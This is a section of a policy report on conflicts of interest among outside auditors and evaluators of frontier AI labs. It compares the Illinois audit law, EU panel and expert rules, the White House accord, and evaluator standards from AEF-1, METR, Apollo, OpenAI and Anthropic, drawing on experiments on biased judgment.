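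David Salant's defence of job moves between regulators and industry is often mentioned alongside Che's, but it relies on a different mechanism. *Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) models repeated dealings between regulators and the managers of public utilities. If both sides serve fixed terms that end together, the firm has little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and later jobs in industry can strengthen that incentive, because each side can respond to the other's past behaviour. This is a reason to expect better-run utilities, but it doesn't show that reviewers who hope to join a lab will write stricter findings. Only evidence from real careers can show whether Che's effect outweighs the pull towards leniency.

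### Cultural capture

In Tirole's model, one party offers a benefit and another accepts it. The legal scholar James Kwak, writing in 2013 about financial regulation before the 2008 crisis, described influence that needs no offer, which he called cultural capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, draw on his account to distinguish three channels of this influence: group identity, status and relationship networks.

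Group identity can make a reviewer lenient when they see the people at the lab as their own kind. A former lab researcher may assume that colleagues who talk about safety the way they do also act on it. Status matters when the reviewer defers to people the field admires. If a famous scientist at the lab calls a risk negligible, a young reviewer may doubt their own reading of the data before they doubt the scientist. Relationship networks matter because the reviewer has to defend a harsh finding to friends.

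None of these channels appears in the leniency condition. The lab makes no offer, the reviewer hides nothing, and an investigator would find no incriminating message. A post-service restriction wouldn't help much, because the reviewer isn't waiting for a job.

Relying on the lab for knowledge probably makes this worse. According to the legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulatory capture is especially likely in fast-changing industries when they know far more than their regulators and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, which in AI often means the dominant companies. The article is about lawmakers, but a reviewer who learns what "normal" monitoring looks like from the lab under audit is in much the same position.

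### Experiments on biased judgment

Psychologists have tested whether people can put a loyalty aside when asked to be impartial. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments, the first with 139 professional auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. Each auditor read five invented cases in which US accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others to imagine working for an outside investor considering buying into it.

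Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the role made no difference. It amounts to less than half a case per auditor, out of five cases. But the auditors had only read a line about who had hired them, with no fee at stake and no client to face. They also had reasons to be on guard, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice.

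The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side. They read about a fictional company, and the agents advised their clients on its price. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's true value. The experimenters asked the agents to be as impartial as they could and paid them a bonus if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of eight professors had settled on.

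The sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had nothing to gain from slanting these private figures, so they presumably believed them. The agents also misjudged their own bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

Moore and colleagues had expected money to make the bias worse. Some agents received a flat $9, others earned more if their client did well, and others hoped the client would reward them with future business. The pay scheme had no significant effect on the agents' private estimates. This doesn't show that money is harmless, because an experiment with 56 agents split among three pay schemes could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a few dollars is a poor stand-in for a million-dollar job.

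The third experiment, with another 112 people, varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. Again the sellers' agents gave higher private estimates, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and closeness made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, by about $2 million, but this could have been chance. The closest ties tested were a few minutes' chat, so the result doesn't show that years of friendship have no effect.

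The agents were also overconfident. In the third experiment, 57% of them bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right. So a reviewer's assurance that they can set a tie aside is weak evidence that they can.

These results apply most directly to AI reviewers whom the lab hires, as under the Illinois law, and to those who once had to defend the lab's work. A former employee who spent two years telling outsiders that a monitoring system was sound was in the same position as the agents in the experiments, but for much longer. The experiments are weak evidence about a reviewer whose only tie is a small shareholding.

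Moore and colleagues doubted that heavier penalties would solve the problem. People can't correct a bias they don't notice, and a distant, unlikely punishment influences them less than a client who is present. So raising *q* or *F* in the leniency condition might deter a corrupt reviewer but leave a sincere one just as biased. To address sincere bias, it would make more sense to change who does the judging.

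### How experts think AI companies exert influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with US, UK and EU specialists in AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The researchers showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in the United States.

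Agenda-setting, or steering attention towards some problems and away from others, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Influence through status and influence over the media each came up in seven. Most interviewees did not think the AI industry had captured US policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. None suggested that regulators identified with the industry in the way Kwak had described in finance.

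Agenda-setting is probably the most important way a tie can lead to a lenient finding in an AI audit. A lab that persuades reviewers to concentrate on one danger may not need to influence their conclusions about another, because they may barely examine it. OpenAI's published list of areas for outside assessors could have this effect even if the company wrote it in good faith.

Some interviewees saw no major problem yet with people moving between government and industry, while others thought one could develop once regulations existed. One of them compared AI with the young nuclear energy industry of the 1950s, and saw a particular risk because most credible leaders on AI policy either had ties to the AI industry or would seek jobs in it after working in government. Another interviewee noted that auditors were already speaking at the same events as people from the industry. Many interviewees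 thought that no targeted measure would do much about cultural capture.

These opinions come from a small, non-random group and are mostly about lawmaking. They were collected before labs began hosting embedded evaluators and before Illinois required audits. But some interviewees expected the trouble to start with regulation, which has since begun.

In a later study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) sorted ways of capturing AI regulation into 27 mechanisms and searched for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. They found 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and attempts to evade or reinterpret existing law. One of the arguments that most often accompanied them was that regulation stifles innovation.

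Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency but say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. Their counts depend on what journalists notice. Journalists report on lobbying campaigns and lawsuits, but almost never on a reviewer who softens one word in a draft.

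## What do laws and government agreements require of AI lab auditors?

Existing rules deal mainly with an auditor's current financial ties. They put few limits on an auditor who used to work for the lab, and almost none on one who later joins it. Illinois will require large labs to hire an auditor every year. The European Union appoints its own experts and also expects labs to bring in outside evaluators. At the federal level in the United States, labs have made only voluntary promises.

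### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, often called SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it made Illinois the third US state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers and the first to require independent audits. California and New York require labs only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

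Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers a lab that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a lab first meets this definition, whichever is later.

The auditor checks whether the lab has complied with one section of the Act, which requires the lab to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The lab writes its own framework. If the framework promised a week of testing before each release, the auditor would check that the lab tested for a week, but the Act would not require the auditor to judge whether a week was enough. The required audit doesn't cover the duty to report safety incidents, which is in a different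 section.

**Competence.** The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists, many of whom would probably come from labs. A new panel might find this requirement harder to meet, even if its members were the leading experts, because it would have no record of employing anyone.

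Under the Act, a lab may not hire an auditor if either of them has a financial interest in the other. The lab may pay the auditor a fee, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term covers common arrangements such as a separate consulting contract or the free model access that METR receives from labs. The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". A court might interpret that phrase to include the accounting profession's independence rules, but the Act doesn't list any of them.

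**Access.** The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published under the Act. The lab may impose security measures, such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises or restricting note-taking and the copying or keeping of material.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements, assess the lab's internal controls in detail, and explain the audit's methods and the kinds of information it used. The report must also name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain how the auditor managed those conflicts. The lead auditor signs the report.

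The lab then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow. These grounds would rarely cover an auditor's old job or shareholding, so the public should normally be able to read about staff conflicts.

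### Can Illinois officials read the full report?

The Act gives state officials no clear right to an unredacted report. The lab must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both offices can also request access to the report, but again "with redactions". But the Act exempts any unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. A lab might volunteer one, or the attorney general might get one through a lawsuit.

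This matters because the lab chooses what to redact. An official who suspects that a lab has hidden an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret would have to start with the lab's own description of the missing passage.

The lab must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years. The Act doesn't require an access log or require the auditor to keep working papers, and the lab can limit the notes an auditor takes or keeps. Suppose that in 2031 an investigator wants to know why an auditor called a departure from the framework minor in 2028. The report should still exist, along with a general account of the evidence, but a record of which documents the auditor opened, and when, might exist only if the lab had chosen to make one.

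### What the Illinois law leaves out

The Act does not require auditors to recuse themselves for any period after working for a lab, restrict the jobs they can take after an audit, or limit how many years the same auditor can serve a lab. An engineer could leave a lab on Friday and join its audit team on Monday, provided the report disclosed the conflict. A lead auditor could sign a favourable report and accept a job at the lab the same day.

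The Act directs enforcement at the lab. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest lab the audit duty covers, one with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The attorney general could plausibly argue that a lab that knowingly hired an auditor with a forbidden interest had failed to get the required audit. But the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who hides a conflict, so deterring one would depend on other laws, such as fraud law, or on professional discipline.

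Suppose Lab A hires the seven-member panel from the earlier example as its auditor. The member who left Lab A a year ago could take part and even sign as lead auditor. The report would have to disclose the member's old job if it created a conflict of interest, another term the Act doesn't define.

If this member still owned shares in Lab A, the result would depend on who counts as the auditor. A person auditing alone would clearly have a forbidden financial interest. If the auditor is an organisation, the ban most naturally covers the organisation's own holdings, while the Act requires disclosure for its staff. On that reading, the shareholder could stay on the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a lead auditor should own no direct stake in the lab.

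### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for a standing panel of independent experts. Its members help the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, and can send it formal warnings about risks, called qualified alerts. They don't audit every lab every year, but a public body appoints them as individuals to a standing group, so their rules are the closest existing model for a small audit panel.

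The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission announced on 1 June 2026 that it had filled all 60 places. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew any number of times. The chair and vice-chair can renew those roles only once. The Commission can replace members when their terms end, but it doesn't have to.

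During their term, members may not work for an AI provider, the EU's word for a company that supplies AI systems or models. They also may not have a contract with a provider if the contract could affect their independence. A ban on all contracts might exclude most former employees, because they often remain bound by confidentiality agreements. The rule as written probably allows the Commission to accept an old confidentiality agreement but refuse a paid consultancy.

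Members must declare any interest that could compromise their independence or reasonably appear to, including relevant facts about close family. They must update the declaration when their circumstances change, and the panel's secretariat publishes it with their CV. A member who breaks these rules can lose their place, and the Commission can fill it from a reserve list of qualified applicants.

The Commission can also keep a member with a conflict of interest off a particular task. For each task, it may appoint a lead member, called a rapporteur, and two contributors. It chooses them in consultation with the chair and considers their conflicts of interest, expertise and availability. If the Commission hires a member to evaluate a model and concludes that this could impair their impartiality on a current panel task, the regulation requires it to give that task to someone else.

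A vote by the whole panel is harder to protect from conflicts of interest. A qualified alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of members. If that means a majority of all 60, an alert needs 31 votes. If 12 members with ties to the lab sat out the vote, almost two-thirds of the remaining 48 would have to support the alert. Recusal would then make it harder to warn about the labs with the most ties to the panel. The regulation leaves the details of voting and independence to the panel's own rules of procedure, which could reduce this problem by defining the majority differently.

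The regulation restricts access to confidential information. At least a third of the members, or 20 on a full panel, must authorise a rapporteur's request for information from a lab. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If the Office agrees and obtains the information, only the rapporteur and contributors can see it, for a limited time and for the stated purpose. These limits would make an access log easier to check, but the regulation doesn't expressly require one.

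The former employee of Lab A could join this panel, because the ban on employment applies only during the term. They would probably have to declare the old job, and the Commission could keep them off tasks about Lab A. They would also have to declare any shares they still owned in Lab A, but the regulation doesn't automatically exclude shareholders. It also wouldn't stop them from returning to Lab A after their term, although their duty of confidentiality would continue.

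### Experts who test models for the Commission

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and appoint outside experts to do the work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the rules for those experts. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can recruit the experts through a public call or procurement, or take them directly from the scientific panel.

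When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources. It must also consider contracts with the lab under evaluation, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This 12-month period is the closest thing to a recusal window in the laws described here, but the Commission only has to consider these contracts, so it could still appoint an expert who left the lab three months ago.

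The Commission must also consider an expert's earlier appointments to evaluate models on its behalf. The regulation doesn't specify whether these count for or against the expert, and it doesn't limit their number. The requirement could support a form of rotation if the Commission treats repeated appointments as a reason for caution.

Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment, and the Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. A lab can object to an expert if it gives reasons. An objection could expose a conflict the Commission had missed, but a lab could also use one against a reviewer it expected to be strict. To limit that risk, the regulation lets the Commission dismiss an expert over a lab's objection only if the lab's evidence is clear and unequivocal.

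When the Commission is considering a fine under the same regulation, the lab can send outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the confidential file. If one of them takes a job with the lab or a competitor during the investigation or in the following three years, both that person and the lab must promptly inform the Commission. The provisions on the Commission's own evaluators contain no similar duty. An evaluator's move to the lab seems at least as relevant to public trust, and extending the duty to evaluators would add little burden, since it wouldn't stop anyone from taking a job.

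Unusually, the regulation also lets the Commission require a lab to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access to a model, where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Uuk's (2026) *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, supported this power because a lab could otherwise watch the tests and adapt its model. An access log can help hold reviewers to account, but if the lab keeps the log, it can also see what they are looking for. The rule doesn't prevent the Commission from keeping its own log.

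Uuk thought the draft's independence rules were too weak. He compared them with those of the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The draft also lacked a duty to declare conflicts. The Commission added that duty to the final text, but not the 12-month post-service restriction Uuk recommended.

Uuk accepted that strict limits on past employment could leave too few evaluators. He therefore proposed a transition until 2 August 2028, during which experts could be appointed straight from the labs. After that, an expert would be automatically excluded if a relationship with any provider in the previous 12 months created a conflict. The Commission would consider ties between 12 and 36 months old only if they were to the lab under evaluation, and could still appoint the expert.

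Tightening the rules in this order seems sensible, because the shortage should be worst at the start. But the first evaluations, which may set the pattern for later ones, would have the loosest limits on past ties.

Under the current regulation, the Commission must consider the former employee's old contract if they left Lab A 11 months before the evaluation, and may consider it, but doesn't have to, if they left 13 months before. The contract counts even if the Commission wants them to evaluate Lab B, since a recent employee of a competitor might be too harsh. Under Uuk's proposal, the person who left 13 months ago could evaluate Lab B freely, but the Commission would have to consider the old job before assigning them to Lab A.

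### Evaluators hired by labs under the EU code

The evaluators whom labs bring in are separate from the Commission's own experts. The *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that labs can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most capable models, as well as running their own tests. A lab can skip external evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the lab searches early and can't find suitable evaluators.

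The field is so small that the stricter the test of independence, the more often a lab could truthfully report that nobody had passed it and use the exception for a failed search. A very strict test might therefore lead to fewer outside evaluations without making the remaining ones much better. But under a lax test, labs could meet their commitment with evaluators who depended on them.

The AI Office is still working out what "qualified" and "independent" should mean for evaluators. It presented a proposal at a workshop with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which introduces the report, describes a planned system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in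 the relevant danger and be free from the lab's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office presents the proposal as its current view, which may change.

A score for independence can distinguish between an evaluator that gets 2% of its income from a lab and one that gets 60%, which a simple ban can't do. But if the AI Office adds this score to the one for skills, a highly skilled evaluator might pass despite close ties to the lab. A separate minimum for independence would prevent this.

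These requirements would apply to outside organisations that labs engage. The AI Office's invitation to the workshop, *Call for participants* (European Commission, 2026), excluded the scientific panel and the Commission's own experts from the discussion. So the same person could face one test when a lab hires their employer and another when the Commission appoints them directly.

It isn't yet clear how the scoring would treat the former employee of Lab A. If they now worked for an evaluator with 30 staff, their old job might barely affect the evaluator's score, even if they led the evaluation of Lab A. A system that scores organisations would need an additional rule for the people on each evaluation.

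### The White House accord and federal proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, and the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more critically summarized the terms for the companies partly as "police yourselves".

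The accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether a lab's safeguards work, and for an independent board committee to oversee the findings and the company's response. But as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, it doesn't define who qualifies to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI assurance services and could gain from stricter professional requirements. That is a reason to be cautious about her preferred solution, which includes accreditation where appropriate, but it doesn't change what the accord omits.

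Without a definition of independence, a lab could claim to meet its commitment by hiring a firm that had helped design the controls under review, as in one of Desai's examples. It could also hire the former employee from the seven-member panel, however recently that person had left. Any limits would have to come from the lab's own policies, the evaluator's rules or another law.

U.S. federal law doesn't yet require audits of AI labs. One proposal in the House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a subtitle on transparency, "independent verification" and whistleblowers. The version dated 2 June 2026 was a discussion draft.

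A federal rule could replace the Illinois audit even if Congress did not expressly override state law. The Illinois Act lets a lab comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated for that purpose. To qualify, the federal document must, among other things, require independent third-party audits on terms substantially equivalent to Illinois's, or stricter. The White House accord would be a poor candidate because it is voluntary and does not define independence. A detailed federal standard might qualify, but if its conflict-of-interest rules were weaker than Illinois's, the state would have to decide whether it was still substantially equivalent.

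### How the rules compare

| Rules | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Personal ties | Time limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | The lab | The lab; the fee can't depend on results | Auditor and lab can't have a financial interest in each other; report discloses staff conflicts | None | Attorney general can seek penalties from the lab |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission | The Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | No job or compromising contract with a provider; public declarations | Two-year terms, with unlimited renewals | Exclusion from a task or dismissal |
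| Experts who test models for the Commission | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | Commission weighs ties; experts declare interests | Looks back at least 12 months, with no automatic ban | Commission can end the appointment |
| EU Code of Practice | The lab | Usually the lab | AI Office is developing a score for independence | Not settled | AI Office checks whether labs comply with the AI Act |
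| White House accord | The lab | Not specified | Not defined | None | None; the accord is voluntary |

The Illinois law focuses on the contract between a lab and an audit firm, so it is stricter about fees than about careers. The rules for the EU's scientific panel focus on individuals and would be easier for a public authority to copy, but they work partly because the panel is large. If a third of its 60 members had ties to a lab, the Commission could still choose a rapporteur and two contributors from the other 40. The seven-member panel needs five people for a finding, so it could not audit a lab if three of its members had disqualifying ties to it.

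## What rules have evaluators and AI labs set for themselves?

Neither Illinois nor the EU stops an auditor from joining a lab straight after auditing it, so any such limit has to come from a contract or an organisation's own policy. Evaluators and labs have written several sets of voluntary rules since late 2025. Some are stricter about money than the law is, and most rely heavily on disclosure. No outside body enforces these rules, and the organisations that wrote them can change them.

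### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include METR and Transluce. It includes a checklist for evaluators to report the conditions they worked under. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes and criticises the standard's main conflict-of-interest clauses in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.

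Clause 2.2 reads, "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is the lab whose model the evaluator is testing. An evaluator would not meet this condition if the lab owned it or could dismiss its managers.

Clause 2.4 sets a general duty of disclosure: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." Clause 2.4(3) requires the evaluator to disclose any of its shares owned by a competitor of the lab. Clause 2.4(5) covers staff on the evaluation who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

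One member of the seven-member panel left Lab A a year ago. On an audit of Lab A, the panel could truthfully answer "No" to the employment question, but it would still have to decide whether a year-old job was a "potential" conflict "relevant to the evaluation". It probably was. Most of the dispute about AEF-1 is about this gap between narrow questions and a broad duty.

METR included the AEF-1 checklist in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and Transluce plans to use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI.

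### The Forum's letter to the labs

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators in every leading lab, the Forum published an open letter on how labs should do it. More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

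1. Evaluators should be independent, keep editorial control, and disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest.
2. Labs should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the lab's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak to the lab's board without a filter.
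4. Labs should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should get the access that the lab's own senior risk staff have, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

As a minimum for the first condition, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and the evaluator should not accept any reward that depends on its findings. This is broader than clause 2.2 of AEF-1 because it rules out ownership by any frontier AI company, not only control by the lab under evaluation.

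But these minimums apply to organisations. The letter sets no recusal period for someone who has just left a lab, and no restrictions on evaluators after their service ends. A lab that offered an evaluator's employee a job in exchange for a mild report would violate the spirit of the ban on contingent rewards. It would be harder to fault a lab that offered the job without stating a condition, even if the employee inferred one.

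Under the third condition, a lab's redactions to a report should be time-limited and should protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. The labs' actual terms are looser, as in the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The letter is not binding. The Forum calls its list incomplete and writes that "far more work will be necessary" to make embedded evaluators effective.

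### METR's outsider test and Apollo's recusal rule

METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and to disclosing in its reports any that it has not mitigated. To decide whether a tie is a conflict, it considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew of the tie would trust the assessment materially less.

Unlike a checklist, this test can catch ties that nobody thought to list, such as an evaluator renting a room from a lab's head of safety. It also directs attention away from whether the evaluator feels biased, which is a poor guide to actual bias. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents badly underestimated how much their role had shifted their own estimates.

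The test's main weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the outsider. People who have spent years around lab employees may find it normal for an evaluator to share a house with one, while a retired judge or a pensions regulator might not. The word "materially" is also open to argument. If staff test one tie at a time, five ties could each pass even though together they would worry almost anyone. METR could reduce all three problems by putting the facts, without names, to a few real outsiders.

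Apollo Research relies more on fixed rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) has four commitments on conflicts:

- Apollo does not accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It does not take grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, or expects to evaluate, outside the contracts for that work.
- It recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation.
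- It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

The recusal rule is stricter than AEF-1, which would only require disclosure. It would take the shareholder on the seven-member panel off the audit of Lab B, whatever the shares were worth. But Apollo's published summary doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a pending job offer would count.

The two organisations also differ on fees. Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price, at least until the field develops a better arrangement. METR takes no money from labs, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo's approach gives it income that doesn't depend on donors, but also gives it more reason to keep its clients happy.

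### OpenAI's cool-off periods and publication terms

Labs have begun to set conflict rules too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, includes "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods" among the protocols for its four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). In principle, this goes further than the Illinois law.

How much a cooling-off period protects the public depends on whom it binds. A lab can easily keep a promise not to hire an assessor for a year, because it controls its own hiring. An evaluator's promise to keep recent lab employees off an assessment addresses past ties but not future ones. An agreement with one lab may not cover an assessor who leaves for its main competitor. If the lab and the evaluator are the only parties, they could agree to waive the period unless the terms give someone else a say.

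Six assessors from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under the publication terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

The terms also restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information, which the terms call attestation, or Apollo must establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo could look for records of the gap or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If Apollo found no records and OpenAI declined, Apollo could publish that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, but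 readers might never learn that the system had been switched off.

This rule has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer can be wrong and a casual remark is weak evidence. But it gives OpenAI some control over what staff will say but nobody has written down, which is the evidence a lab would most like to suppress.

Transluce has a shorter pilot, lasting six weeks from early December, and accepts no payment. OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. If it found that a released model was honest and an internal one was deceptive, its public report could include only the reassuring result. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

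OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors also included time to fix problems before the findings are published, Constantin reported. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. It makes less sense if the finding is that a lab overstated its safety, because the lab could then announce its correction on the same day as the criticism.

Researchers have complained that the programme is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive promised, and Apollo has described limits on its contact with staff. In reply, OpenAI told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no standards for embedded evaluations currently exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce found AEF-1 usable for this pilot, so OpenAI had a starting point, although there may be no accepted standard written specifically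 for embedding.

### Anthropic's definition of independence

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company looks for evaluators who have expertise and are independent, meaning that they don't hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally.

The equity rule is simple to apply, but dependence is a matter of degree. Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic pays Accenture for the work but acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. The fee may be so small a part of Accenture's income that the firm would barely notice losing it. METR gets no fee, but it needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building and uses free tokens from labs in its research. METR might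 therefore be less dependent than Accenture financially but more dependent operationally.

Applying the Forum's letter would also mean asking whether Accenture and Anthropic do other significant business with each other. A consultancy could be indifferent to an audit fee but still care a great deal about a larger contract elsewhere in the lab.

### Stricter rules proposed by Brundage and colleagues

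Brundage and colleagues published their recommendations in January 2026, before most of these arrangements existed. To protect auditors' independence, they propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. They also urge the field to explore payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on labs.

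Standard terms are meant to prevent labs from shopping for a favourable auditor. If two evaluators are competent but one insists on publishing all its main evidence while the other accepts broad redactions, a lab has an obvious reason to choose the second, and the first has a reason to relax its terms next time. If all labs and evaluators used the same terms, they could not bargain over them. Each evaluator still negotiates its own agreement, even within OpenAI's single programme.

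Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation from those who break the rules. This body would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants who audit US listed companies. Nothing comparable exists under the voluntary rules, so an evaluator that conceals a conflict risks its reputation and perhaps a contract, but has no accreditation to lose.

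Their proposal to use recent lab employees only as subcontractors for narrow technical tasks would also suit the seven-member panel. The member who used to work at Lab A might show the audit team which monitoring records the lab keeps and how to search them. Another member would decide whether the gaps in those records were serious and sign the finding. The panel would get most of the benefit of the former employee's knowledge without letting them judge their former colleagues' work.

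A technical task can still influence the result, since whoever runs the search decides what others see. A second person could repeat part of the search as a check. The compromise also doesn't suit someone who hopes to join the lab, because a job applicant usually lacks the inside knowledge that may justify an exception for a former employee.

### METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. The assessment was an early test of these rules under unusually deep access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power,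 staffing and the use of AI.

Anthropic did not pay METR, but it supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure depended on several judgments. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that estimate substantially uncertain.

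An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic would have had ample discretion to do so, though it isn't obvious which number the company would have preferred. A high figure might impress investors but alarm regulators. Conflict rules designed only to detect leniency could miss an evaluator who exaggerated a lab's progress.

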